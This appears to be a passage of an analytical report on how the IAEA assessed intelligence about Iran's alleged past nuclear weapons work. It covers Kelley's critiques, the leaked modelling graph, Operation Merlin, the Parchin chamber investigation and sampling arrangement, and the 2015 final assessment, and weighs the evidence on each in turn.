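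Kelley had little trust in the people in the Secretariat who worked on weaponization. He guessed that there were only two or three of them, because the Agency feared leaks and kept the group small. He said they had no equivalent of the peer review that intelligence agencies use, and he saw no sign that they remembered earlier forgeries. He thought a wider review would have caught, for example, the Agency's claim that the detonators in the documents had few non-nuclear uses. Oil companies use such detonators to perforate well pipes, and armies also use them.

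The example is less decisive than it sounds, because Kelley conceded that oil work does not need the precision of a nuclear weapon, though he said some military uses come close. The Agency's word "few" is wrong if it covers every detonator of this kind, but may be right if it covers only those precise enough for a weapon. The complaint that the Agency lacked scepticism also goes too far, because it had questioned its main supplier of intelligence about forensics and sources. Still, the Agency published nothing to show that anyone outside a small team had reviewed the whole annex.

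An article quoted in Arms Control Law's *I Love Bob Kelley* (2014) traced the problem to the Agency's purpose. It argued that Agency staff, who are trained to account for nuclear material, were now making technical judgements about weapons work they did not know well. The Agency can borrow specialists from states that have nuclear weapons, as it did to identify the missile's payload, but it then relies on governments for both the evidence and part of the expertise needed to judge it.

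### The years after 2003

Kelley's more serious criticism concerned the dates of the evidence. In an article republished in January 2012 by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where he then worked, he accepted that Iran had once had a nuclear weapons programme. He wanted to know whether Iran had restarted it, and found that all but three of the items offered as evidence were undated or came from before 2004. The three were the modelling studies of 2008 and 2009, the experiments with a smaller explosive initiation system, and the four-year programme on a neutron initiator that supposedly began around 2006.

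Kelley thought the first two were impossible to evaluate, because the Agency attributed them only to "two Member States". For the third, he pointed to the two-page paper that ElBaradei had rejected in 2009. He wrote that it contained mistakes a native Farsi speaker would be unlikely to make, and that it seemed to have been typed with Arabic word-processing software. It reminded him of papers that the Sunday Times had given the IAEA in 1995, which purported to show that Iraq had resumed its weapons programme. The Agency found errors in their format, dates and language, and inspections later that year confirmed that Iraq had not resumed the programme.

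The language errors are good evidence against the paper if they were in the copy the IAEA received. The Times of London had printed a retyped version, and whoever retyped it could have introduced the mistakes or used the Arabic software. Kelley did not say which copy he meant. He also had to infer that the Agency was relying on this paper in 2011, because the Agency cited only a member state as its source, and that state may have supplied better evidence. But he was right that Amano should have told the Board about his predecessor's doubts and explained why he set them aside.

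Heinonen, who had left the Agency, defended the report a week after it appeared. In *Building on the Opportunity of the IAEA Report on Iran* (Heinonen 2011), he admitted that gaps remained but wrote that, according to the report, military nuclear work probably continued. He stressed that people from the old programme had moved to other bodies linked to the military, where some of the work had resumed. A team that stays together can more easily resume its work, but a government that had stopped the project might also keep the team together to keep its experts employed. Heinonen's "probably" was stronger than the Agency's wording, which was that some activities may have continued.

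Albright, by contrast, told Inter Press Service, in Global Issues' *Nuclear Watchdog Details Pre-2003 Weapons Research*, that he was comforted by the evidence that pressure had worked and that Iran had stopped its structured programme in 2003. He added that the Iranians knew how to build a weapon and which problems they still had to solve. The same article called the sourcing for the later years thin because only one state had reported attempts to make parts of a neutron initiator.

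The annex also revived an American argument about the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, in which US agencies had concluded that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003. The Washington Times (2011) called the annex further evidence that the estimate was wrong. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official then at the Arms Control Association, disagreed and complained in *The IAEA's November Report on Iran* (2011) that much of the press had compared the two documents inaccurately.

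The dates mostly support Thielmann. The agencies had expressed high confidence in the halt and only medium confidence that Iran had not restarted by 2007. Modelling done in 2008 and 2009 cannot contradict the agencies' earlier assessment. Neutron work from 2006 could contradict it, but Kelley thought that item was the most doubtful.

Kelley also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the halt. Western agencies had obtained the main collection of documents in 2004, so it could not cover anything later. The programme might seem to end around then only because the Agency's best source ended then. This is a reason to doubt anyone who was sure that Iran had stopped or that it had continued. Kelley suspected that Iran might still have a programme, but thought the report did not establish this.

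### The foreign expert

Shortly before the report came out, the Washington Post identified the foreign expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, then 76, who had worked for decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a secret Soviet nuclear weapons centre. When the Russian newspaper Kommersant contacted him, he denied being a nuclear physicist or having founded Iran's nuclear programme, and he refused to answer further questions. Worldcrunch published Kommersant's account in English.

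Albright's institute pointed out in The Iran Primer's *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* that the Agency had not accused him of either thing. He gave a fuller denial a few days later, saying he had only taught Iranian students to make tiny synthetic diamonds for grinding and polishing (Maher 2011, *Russian Scientist Denies Helping Iran's Nuclear Program*).

In *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, Porter (2011) went further in Danilenko's defense, claiming that he had worked only on nanodiamonds since the start of his career. Danilenko did have a reputation in that field. Vladimir Padalko, who ran a nanodiamond company where Danilenko had worked from 1992 to 1996, told Kommersant that Danilenko had first made nanodiamonds with explosions in 1962.

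But the claim that Danilenko did nothing else does not hold up. Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, a study for Albright's institute, used published research to argue that he had helped develop inward-moving explosions and ways of measuring them, both vital to Soviet weapons. Kelley, who agreed with Porter about much else, said that Danilenko had published with leading weapons scientists and that there was "not much question he knows a lot about nuclear weapons".

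Danilenko's career therefore gave him the knowledge the Agency attributed to him, but neither his publications nor his denial shows what he taught in Iran. An expert would probably deny having helped with a weapon whether he had done so or had taught only how to make diamonds.

### The leaked graph

On 27 November 2012 the Associated Press (2012) published one of the secret documents, a diagram with a Farsi caption. The AP said it showed that Iranian scientists had simulated a weapon with more than three times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials "from a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had leaked it to argue that Iran had to be stopped. A senior diplomat whom the AP described as neutral confirmed that the diagram was among those the IAEA had cited in 2011. It was part of the evidence for the modelling studies of 2008 and 2009, one of Kelley's three items.

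The diagram had two curves, for power and for energy. Power is the rate at which energy is released, so the curves have to agree, just as the distance a car covers has to agree with its speed over the journey. At each moment, the energy released so far should equal the area under the power curve up to that moment:

energy released by time *t* = ∫ power d*t*, from the start to *t*.

The physicists Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the diagram contained a massive error. Yousaf Butt then explained in the Christian Science Monitor article *Flawed graph weakens case against Iran nuclear program* that the curves disagreed by a factor of almost 100,000, and that even an accurate diagram would have shown only what had been in textbooks since the 1950s.

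Three days after its first story, the Associated Press reported in *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried* that diplomats working with the IAEA conceded the mistake in the diagram. They insisted that it still supported their suspicions, especially alongside other documents that remained secret. Several explanations of the error soon circulated.

- The same diplomats suggested that an Iranian scientist, Majid Shahriari, had simplified the diagram for government officials. Assassins had killed him two years earlier, so nobody could ask him.
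- An Inter Press Service article in Common Dreams (2012) argued that someone had adapted the diagram from a very similar one in a scholarly journal, which was available on the internet.
- In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis suggested that "kT" might not mean kilotons at all. In some branches of physics it stands for a constant multiplied by temperature, though he thought this unlikely here.
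- Butt raised the possibility of a hoax by the country that leaked the diagram, or of homework from an Iranian college.

Albright at first thought the diagram looked genuine, though the explosive force it showed seemed to him too large for a planned weapon. He suggested that it came from a series made to understand the process, and that other diagrams in the series might show smaller explosions. He defended it again in an online presentation that December, and Butt and Dalnoki-Veress replied in *A Graphic Distraction*, published in WMD Junction. Lewis believed there was very strong evidence of an Iranian weapons programme up to 2003 and expected documents like this to exist, but he doubted that this one was genuine.

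The error alone does not show whether the diagram was genuine. Real scientists mislabel axes, and a forger who copied a published graph without understanding it could make the same mistake. An Iranian researcher could also have copied the graph, so a match with the journal would not prove forgery either. The other diagrams and the computer files behind them would be better evidence. If the calculations behind the series were sound and only this version had the wrong units, the story about a simplified presentation would be more believable.

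The episode was bad for the Agency whichever explanation is right. It had written in 2011 that it had been able to examine at least some of the modelling material directly, so either it missed an error that outsiders found within days, or it noticed the error and did not tell the Board. When the Associated Press asked about the diagram, the Agency's spokeswoman declined to comment. The Agency did not give its conclusion on the modelling until December 2015.

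Judging the whole file by this one page would be unfair, but the page may not have been the weakest in it. The officials who leaked it wanted to alarm the public and presumably chose a page they thought convincing. Western diplomats believed Israel was responsible for the leak, according to a Guardian report relayed by Common Dreams.

Butt also asked how Iran could "come clean" about a document if someone else had made it. If the calculations were forged, Iran could only deny making them, and the Agency had treated Iran's bare denials as a reason for greater concern.

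### Operation Merlin

A criminal trial in the United States in early 2015 showed that genuine documents could also mislead the Agency. A jury convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking information about an operation called Merlin, which James Risen had described in his 2006 book *State of War*. In February 2000 a Russian scientist working for the CIA took blueprints for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's diplomats in Vienna. The CIA had put flaws in the designs, hoping that Iranian engineers would waste years on them.

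Official documents from the trial added to Risen's account. According to a May 1997 CIA cable quoted in RT's *CIA-planted ‘Evidence’ May Force IAEA Review of Iran’s Alleged Nuke Arms Program* (2015), the aim was to plant "deception information" on Iran's weapons programme to send the programme "down blind alleys". The writer Norman Solomon, who attended the trial, reported in Guernica that the documents showed the operation continuing for years.

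The CIA intended to deceive Iran, and nothing in the published papers shows that it meant to deceive the IAEA. But a planted design could reach the IAEA's file indirectly. An Iranian official could store the blueprint with other papers, and an informant could later copy them all for a foreign service that knew nothing of the operation. That service could then give the copies to the IAEA as Iranian documents. Because the copied blueprint did come from an Iranian office, tests of its paper, its computer data or its chain of custody inside Iran would all support it, but they would not reveal that the design was American and that Iran had never asked for it.

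The problem gets worse if Iranian engineers write about a planted blueprint they have received. Their letters would be genuine, and could seem to corroborate the blueprint by mentioning the same component. Letters that showed people ordering parts or running tests would be real evidence that Iran was interested in the design, but a memo that only recorded the delivery would show very little. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know which papers had been planted, and only the intelligence service that planted them could provide that information.

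Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, told Bloomberg that hostile intelligence agencies might plant a "smoking gun" in Iran for the IAEA to find, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S., Iran Explore Option of 10-Year Nuclear Freeze* (2015). According to the University of Alabama School of Law, Joyner, the international lawyer, told Bloomberg that the case showed the danger of relying on evidence from states whose political aims opposed Iran's.

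Lewis had noticed a possible connection as early as October 2008, when he wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2008) that an item in the IAEA's Iran file sounded "awfully similar" to Merlin. Officials had linked a document about explosives experiments to help from a Russian scientist, and Merlin involved a Russian scientist with designs for a device that fires a weapon's explosives. The officials said the scientist in their case had guided the experiments but had not written the document. The likeness was a good reason to ask Washington whether the two were connected, but it did not show that they were.

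Very little is known about any review. In Bloomberg's *CIA's Nuclear-Bomb Sting Said to Spur Review in Iran Arms Case* (2015), two anonymous Western diplomats said that inspectors would probably re-examine some of their intelligence. One of them added that the Agency used satellite images and open sources as well as spies. Other outlets repeated the report without adding a second source. The Agency does not appear to have announced a review or published any results. It might have carried one out quietly, and it might also have checked for Merlin material years earlier, since Risen's book came out in 2006.

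### The state-level concept

By then the Agency had spent two years defending its use of intelligence in every country, in a dispute over its "state-level concept". Inspectors had traditionally applied much the same checks to every facility of a given type. Under the new approach, the Secretariat considers a state as a whole and uses all the information it has to decide where to concentrate inspections. If some of that information comes from a rival's intelligence service, the rival can influence how closely inspectors examine the state.

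Russia led the objections. Hibbs reported for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2012 that Russian diplomats had begun calling the Agency's system "intelligence-driven" instead of "information-driven". He described Iran as the background to the objections because the Agency was using so much third-party information in that case. Amano said that month that member states gave the changes "basic support" but were asking "how far we should go".

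Some critics wanted the Agency to do much less than it was already doing. Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013) repeated Joyner's view that the Agency had misread its legal powers. Albright's institute had already published a report against him, and he had replied in Arms Control Law's *A Whole ISIS Report Devoted to Little Ol’ Me* (2012) that it contained no persuasive legal argument. Kelley made a narrower demand in The Real News Network's *Is Iran Being Transparent About Its Nuclear Program?*, asking the Agency to be more open about its sources, especially when it presented their claims as fact.

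The Secretariat explained the concept to the Board in a report of August 2013, GOV/2013/38, and in a much longer supplement a year later, GOV/2014/41. It assured governments that the concept gave the Agency no new rights and placed no new obligations on states. It also made general commitments about information from third parties, saying it would assess whether the information was relevant and reliable, compare it with what it knew from other sources, and draw its own conclusions. These commitments covered every state with a safeguards agreement and were much the same as the checks Amano had described for Iran.

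In September 2014 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, welcomed the clarifications, and the dispute quieted. The Agency kept using intelligence from governments. It had given the objectors written assurances, but a state accused on the basis of such intelligence gained no right to see the documents or learn who had supplied them.

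## Checking one claim on the ground: the Parchin building, 2005–2015

One claim in the 2011 annex named an object and a place, so inspectors could try to check it in person. States had told the Agency that in 2000 Iran installed a large chamber for explosive tests in a building at Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres southeast of Tehran. Inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005 but did not enter that building. The Agency's leaders entered it in September 2015 and found it empty.

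### The visits of 2005

In the early 2000s a state told the Agency that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly together with nuclear material. Explosives testing there was hardly surprising, because the complex makes ammunition, rockets and explosives. The Agency studied the satellite images it had and chose several areas to examine.

According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Should Grant the IAEA Further Access to Parchin* (2005), the complex had hundreds of buildings. On the first visit, in January 2005, Iran admitted the inspectors to five of them, all in one of four possible areas. The inspectors saw no relevant equipment there and took environmental samples, usually swipes of dust that a laboratory searches for microscopic particles. The IAEA (2006) reported that they returned on 1 November and took more. Space War's *UN Inspectors Visit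 Sensitive Iranian Military Site* noted that Iran had refused this second visit until that week, and that such visits went beyond what safeguards required.

The two visits uncovered nothing relevant. In the 2011 annex, the IAEA said that none of the areas it had chosen included the building it later suspected. It did not have a location for the chamber until March 2011. The visits were therefore some evidence against nuclear work in the places the inspectors saw, but not evidence about the chamber.

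### The claim and its support

According to the annex, Iran built the chamber for hydrodynamic experiments, in which engineers set off explosives around a stand-in for a weapon's core to see how it compresses. Iran reportedly installed the chamber, constructed a building around it and later raised an earth bank between that building and a neighbouring one. The Agency took the bank as a sign that Iran probably used explosives inside. It attributed the information only to member states, but The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports* traced the Agency's suspicions to "US, Israeli and other intelligence" and the Agency's own research.

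The Agency supported the claim with commercial satellite images it had bought, which it called "consistent with this information". It also wrote that it had used a publication by the foreign expert, Vyacheslav Danilenko, and other evidence to confirm when the cylinder was built and some features of its design.

Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, points out that Danilenko wrote in 2010 of designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, but did not say that anyone had built it or connect it to Iran. The publication therefore shows at most that a man who was in Iran at the time had designed a chamber of this kind. The Agency later used more careful wording, writing in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that information "indicated" that the cylinder matched the chamber in his publications.

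Kelley suspects that the match is circular. He thinks the intelligence probably came from Danilenko's book, which in his view described a future project in Russia. If he is right, the two agree only because one was copied from the other. The dates are consistent with this, since the Agency learned the location the year after Danilenko wrote. A satellite photograph taken in 2000 would be much better evidence, because no later book could have influenced it.

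### What satellites showed after the request

The Agency told Iran in January 2012 which location it meant. Its reports give either January or February as the date of its first request for access. The Express Tribune quotes the Agency explaining why it was asking again after its 2005 visits: "This time, we have additional information." Iran did not agree to the request.

In November 2012, the Agency reported that images from February 2005 to January 2012 showed virtually no activity at or near the building. After the request, the Agency reported, trucks and workers appeared frequently, and large amounts of liquid ran off from the building over a long period. Workers removed the building's outside pipes and shrouded it, demolished five other buildings or structures, and took down the perimeter fence. They also scraped earth from more than 25 hectares, then dug deeper at the location and laid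 new earth. Later images appeared to show that they had rebuilt or refurbished the outer walls and replaced part of the roof. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a Troubling Precedent for Inspections in Iran*, the work continued into the summer of 2015, when the Agency noticed a small extension to an existing building.

The site had been quiet for seven years, so the timing of this activity, just after the Agency's request, is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is good evidence that Iran was reacting to the Agency's interest, but weaker evidence of why, because a government might clear a military site to hide a nuclear weapons experiment, a conventional military secret or an embarrassing spill. Iran called the allegation of nuclear activities at Parchin "baseless". The Agency's report recorded no Iranian explanation for the earthworks.

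The Agency also described the building with more certainty than its evidence supported. In November 2012 it wrote of "the containment vessel building", which implied that someone had seen the vessel there. By 2015 it used the phrase "the main building of interest".

### The arrangement for sampling

In July 2015 Iran and the Agency agreed on the Road-map, a timetable for settling the questions raised in the annex. The Iran Primer's *Iran and UN Watchdog Agree on Roadmap* quotes Amano's announcement that the Road-map included "a separate arrangement regarding the issue of Parchin". That arrangement was confidential.

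On 19 August the Associated Press reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at the site. It dropped some details from a later version of the story, and critics attacked its reporting. The next day the AP released the text of a draft of the side deal between Iran and the IAEA, which the Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015) reprinted. Two anonymous officials said the final version of the deal was no different.

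Under the draft, Iran would first give the Agency photographs and videos of agreed locations. It would then provide seven samples from inside one building and two from points outside the Parchin complex. Iran would use the Agency's containers and seals but its own equipment, which had to meet the Agency's specifications. The Director General would then visit "as a courtesy by Iran", and a one-day technical meeting would follow. The draft did not include samples from the ground beside the building, where most of the digging had taken place.

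Two disputes followed, the first about secrecy. Amano (2015), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, said he had a legal duty to keep the arrangement confidential, as he did with hundreds of others. An article from the Carnegie Endowment added that Iran could share such details if it wished, and had shared some with American negotiators. It acknowledged that Congress might be unhappy at being left out. The White House (2015) denied that there was any "self-inspection" and said it had briefed Congress in classified sessions. Amano's legal argument seems valid, but the Agency was now keeping a secret for Iran, as it had for the states that accused Iran, and outsiders again had to take its word that the work was sound.

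### Who took the samples

The second dispute was about who took the samples. The Agency's own experts usually do this, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*. After his visit, Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that "the Iranian side played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples". The Associated Press' *UN agency* (2015) reported that, according to diplomats, Iran had made this a condition of any investigation at Parchin.

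Accounts differ on whether IAEA inspectors were present when the samples were taken. Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts at Parchin would observe the sampling (*Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*). But Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said in The Jordan Times that Iranian experts had taken the samples "in the absence of IAEA inspectors". Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, described monitoring by video, still cameras and GPS.

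In a well-known defence of the method, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, wrote that Iranian swiping would be unusual but not technically compromising if it took place "in the physical presence and direct line of sight of IAEA inspectors", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20*. If Kamalvandi was right, the sampling did not meet that condition. Heinonen, the Agency's former head of safeguards, accepted that the inspectors had directed the work from elsewhere. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, he called the method a troubling precedent and added that the public did not know whether the inspectors had watched live or received recordings afterwards.

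The Agency answered by describing its chain of custody. Varjoranta (2015), in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, divided sampling into twelve elements, including choosing the spots, testing the equipment, looking for weaknesses, having independent reviewers check the process, and keeping the swiping under continuous surveillance. If custody is broken at any point, the team has to start again. He said that Iran took part in only one of the twelve elements and that the Agency had cooperated in this way with more than 40 states.

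Iran carried out only one of the twelve elements, but it was an especially important one, swiping the surfaces. Cameras and GPS can show where the technician swiped, and seals can show that nobody exchanged the sample later, but it is harder to judge from a video whether he swiped thoroughly. The state of the building was a larger problem. Iran had been renovating it for three years, and even a perfect chain of custody cannot recover dust removed before sampling.

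### What the Agency found

Amano and Varjoranta entered the building on 20 September 2015. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that appeared incomplete. The Agency did not explain what the floor might indicate.

Iran now said that it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. In the laboratory results, the Agency found no explosive compounds, or chemicals used to make them, that would have pointed to long-term storage. This counts only moderately against Iran's account, because the refurbishment could have removed traces of storage as well as traces of a test. The Agency therefore wrote that its information "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building".

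In a footnote, the Agency reported two particles that appeared to be chemically processed natural uranium. It judged that so few particles were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material". That was sensible, because a person can carry a particle or two into a building from somewhere else.

The most useful evidence came about because Iran disputed the Agency's satellite images on 14 October, producing an aerial photograph of its own. The Agency then obtained new images from different sources, including a commercial one. They supported earlier indications that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000. The Agency's report described these images but did not reproduce them, so outsiders could not judge how clear they were.

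### Refuted, confirmed or no longer testable

An inspection refutes a claim if it finds something that would be very unlikely if the claim were true, and confirms it if the finding would be very unlikely if the claim were false. A finding that is about equally likely either way does not test the claim, however carefully the inspectors worked.

The visit showed that there was no chamber in the building at the time. It did not refute the claim that Iran had installed one in 2000, because the Agency would have found the same empty, renovated room whether Iran had removed a chamber or never installed one. Arms Control Law's *Elephant Not in the Room* (2015) nevertheless called the chamber story "now-debunked" less than two weeks after the visit. The earthworks do not prove that the chamber existed, either.

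The images come closest to confirming that a large cylinder was at the location in 2000. They cannot show that the cylinder was strong enough to contain explosions, or that anyone fired a charge in it. Samples from an untouched building might have settled whether Iran had tested explosives there with uranium, but after 2012 sampling could probably no longer do so. The Agency reached no conclusion about whether the experiments took place, and wrote that Iran's activities had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify.

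Iran was responsible for that loss because it altered the site, which is a fair reason to trust its denial less. But losing the test does not make the accusation true, and it would be unfair to treat the missing samples as if they had contained uranium.

### Kelley's doubts

Kelley wrote his paper ten days after the visit and before the Agency obtained the new images. He argued that the chamber had never existed, partly because Iran could not have removed it unseen. He described the alleged chamber as a huge steel vessel inside a block of reinforced concrete. Workers would have had to break up the concrete, cut up the steel and truck everything away, while satellites could photograph the site several times a day. Kelley also argued that Amano should have seen traces of the foundation.

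If the chamber was that difficult to remove, the empty building is stronger evidence in Iran's favour than the previous paragraphs allowed. But the Agency had reported trucks, a shrouded building and a partly replaced roof, which would be consistent with removing it. Iran might also have removed the chamber before February 2005, when the images of the quiet years begin. The Agency's information was that Iran used the building only until late 2003.

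Kelley's second argument was that Iran had no use for such a chamber. Hydrodynamic tests are "done outdoors on firing tables," he said in Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011). In an expert report quoted in Arms Control Law's *Paving, Penetrators and the Parchin Probe* (2013), he called a chamber "neither necessary nor particularly useful" for a first nuclear weapon. He also found it odd that Iran would put a secret facility beside a main road with little security.

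The annex gives a possible reason for using a closed chamber, which is that it could stop nuclear material from contaminating the site. States that tested outdoors did not expect IAEA inspectors to look for particles, but Iran had reason to. This reason applies only to tests that use uranium, and Kelley found the annex inconsistent about which tests the chamber was for. The annex said it was for hydrodynamic experiments, but then called it suitable for the type of experiment it had described at Marivan, which tested the explosive initiation system. Kelley says such tests use no uranium, so there would be nothing to contain. In 2015 the Agency mentioned only hydrodynamic experiments.

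Kelley also doubted that Iran could have made the vessel. Danilenko was supposedly still designing it in 1999 and 2000, and Kelley saw no sign that the factory named as its builder could do such work. The images of a cylinder weaken this objection but don't rule it out, because a large cylinder isn't necessarily a blast chamber. LobeLog's *IAEA*, a critical article on the final assessment, faults the Agency for leaving out Danilenko's statement that the chamber in his book was for making nanodiamonds. That would have been an innocent use for a chamber at Parchin, but Iran instead said it had only ever stored chemicals in the building.

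Kelley's explanation for the earthworks is the least convincing part of his case. He thinks Iran was most likely testing how well the Agency could interpret satellite images and what evidence it had. He takes the workers' failure to clear the ground all the way round the building as proof that they were not removing traces. But they could have cleared only the places where they expected to find traces. Iran could also have learned what the Agency knew by letting the inspectors in and listening to their questions.

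## The final assessment of December 2015

Parchin was one of the twelve areas of the 2011 annex that the Agency had committed to report on by the end of 2015. Reaching that commitment had taken most of four years. Between January 2012 and May 2013, Iranian and Agency officials held ten rounds of talks in Vienna and Tehran on a "structured approach", a document setting out how to resolve the annex's questions. They never agreed on a text. In October 2013, according to the IAEA, both sides concluded that the talks were deadlocked and that they needed a new approach.

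On 11 November 2013 the IAEA and Iran replaced their earlier plan with a more modest one, the Framework for Cooperation, under which Iran would carry out practical measures a few at a time. Fifteen of the eighteen measures concerned Iran's declared nuclear programme, and Iran completed all of those before the end of 2014. The other three concerned the annex to the 2011 report. By July 2015 Iran had carried out one of them, on detonators, and had held technical discussions on the other two.

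### The Road-map and the nuclear deal

On 14 July 2015 Amano and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, signed the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). On the same day Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, known as the nuclear deal, with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Under the deal, Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

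The Road-map was mostly a timetable. Iran had until 15 August to send written explanations and related documents, and the Agency had until 15 September to send questions about anything unclear. Experts would then meet in Tehran. This work had to be finished by 15 October, and Amano had to give the Board his final assessment by 15 December.

Both sides kept to the schedule. The Agency sent its questions on 8 September, a week early. For each of the twelve areas, it listed the indicators from the annex, reviewed what it had learned since 2011, and asked its questions. Its experts met Iranian officials on seven days in September and October, and inspectors worked at particular locations on five. The two sides held a last technical meeting in Vienna on 24 November.

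This was quick for a subject that the Agency had been raising with Iran for ten years, and the nuclear deal was the reason. The American ambassador, Henry Ensher, told the Board that the deal called for the six governments to submit a resolution ending the Secretariat's work on possible military dimensions, according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015). A State Department spokesman, quoted by EA WorldView, said the governments would first close the issue and "then, after that, we can focus on implementing" the deal. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, likewise said that implementation could go ahead only once the case was closed.

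The findings had little influence on the nuclear deal. MEMRI (2015), a Washington institute that studies Middle Eastern media, complained that even a completely negative report was not supposed to affect the deal, because Iran had agreed only to cooperate with the investigation. That seems a fair reading of the Road-map, which required Iran to give explanations but set no test of whether they were true or complete. Iran therefore had a strong reason to meet the deadlines but very little reason to admit anything, since an admission would have embarrassed it at home and abroad and a denial did not put the deal at risk.

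The Road-map also committed the Agency to take Iran's "security concerns" into account. Iran declined to discuss some subjects because of their conventional military uses, much as it had in 2008.

### The twelve areas compared

Amano sent the Board his final assessment on 2 December 2015. The Agency had reviewed its information on each of the twelve areas and then considered the amount, type, and consistency over time of that information. The table compares the assessment's conclusions with those of 2011.

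| Area | What the 2011 annex said | What the Agency learned afterwards | What the 2015 report concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme structure | An organised programme, the AMAD Plan, ended in late 2003; some work resumed later | Iran denied the programme but confirmed much of the information about organisations | A structure suitable for coordinating relevant work existed before the end of 2003; later work was not coordinated |
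| Procurement | Cover companies; attempts to buy equipment useful for a weapon | Iran repeated its earlier explanation and denial | No conclusion; no information on attempts after 2007 |
| Nuclear material | A project to supply uranium for secret enrichment | Inspectors visited the Gchine mine; the Agency re-evaluated a gap in Iran's accounts | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late |
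| Uranium metal components | Possible receipt of a weapon design; preparatory work | Iran denied metal work for weapons and would not discuss similar work | No indications of activities directly traceable to the smuggling network's designs |
| Detonators | Development in 2002–2003, with few non-nuclear uses | Iran cited accidents and the oil industry | Relevant to a weapon; civilian and conventional use is growing |
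| Explosive initiation system | Access to a design concept; a large experiment in 2003 | Iran acknowledged related work for conventional arms | Relevant to a weapon and to a small number of other uses |
| Explosive tests with substitute materials | Mock components; a test chamber at Parchin | The inspection of Parchin | Information does not support Iran's account of the building |
| Computer modelling | Studies of a weapon core in 2008 and 2009 | More intelligence; similarities to published Iranian papers | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 |
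| Neutron initiator | Manufacture, possible experiments and a later four-year programme | One indicator proved weaker; Iran showed other neutron research | No conclusion |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | Trials of firing equipment; a paper on logistics and safety | Nothing | No conclusion |
| Fitting a payload into a missile | Engineering studies in 2002–2003 | Videos of three workshops and visits to two | The two workshops exist; nothing on the studies themselves |
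| Payload firing system | Work on a prototype | Nothing | No conclusion |

The Agency wrote that it had received no additional information since 2011 on procurement, preparations for a test or the payload firing system. Its only new information on the missile concerned the workshops. Apart from procurement, these were areas where the evidence pointed most plainly to a weapon and where it relied most heavily on the alleged studies documentation. The annex had made the allegations public, but four years later no government or intelligence service had given the Agency anything to add on these subjects.

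The lack of further evidence does not prove the documents false. If the work ended in 2003, there might have been little left to collect by 2011, and anyone who had more evidence might have preferred not to share it. Still, the missile work was what had first made the documents so alarming, and the Agency's evidence about it continued to come almost entirely from those documents.

### A flawed process and a gap in the accounts

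The Agency's most damaging judgement about any of the documents concerned the uranium salts. It assessed that the process design was "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. Iranian officials had pointed out flaws in the process diagram in 2008, and Heinonen had conceded some inconsistencies then, but the Secretariat had not previously been so blunt with the Board.

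Iran took the poor design as further proof of forgery, although a small military group working apart from the civilian experts might also have produced it. The Agency did not choose between these explanations and wrote only that, according to its information, the work had not reached an advanced stage. The poor design is better evidence of what Iran could have achieved than of who wrote the document, because a process that worked badly would have been a poor way to obtain uranium secretly, whoever designed it.

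The Gchine mine also lost much of its importance. The intelligence had presented it as a possible source of uranium for undeclared work between 2000 and 2003. After visiting the mine in 2014, the Agency assessed that the activities there matched Iran's declarations and that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of nuclear material before 2006. This conclusion is fairly strong because it rests partly on access to the site, but it does not explain why the civilian project's number appeared in the military documents.

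The Agency also settled the discrepancy at the Tehran research laboratory, where inspectors had measured 19.8 kg less natural uranium than the operator declared. It re-evaluated the figures in 2014 and found the amount "within the uncertainties associated with nuclear material accountancy and related measurements". The reasoning behind such a finding is simple. The operator's figure and the inspectors' figure both contain errors. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the uncertainties in the two figures, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference between them is:

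*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

Under a common rule of thumb, a gap of up to about twice the uncertainty is compatible with no loss. For the 19.8 kg gap to pass that test, the uncertainty would have to be at least 9.9 kg, or about 3.7% of the 270.7 kg that Iran had declared. The Agency did not publish its uncertainty or say which test it used. But an uncertainty that large is believable because part of the material was process waste, in which uranium may be mixed unevenly with other substances and is hard to measure.

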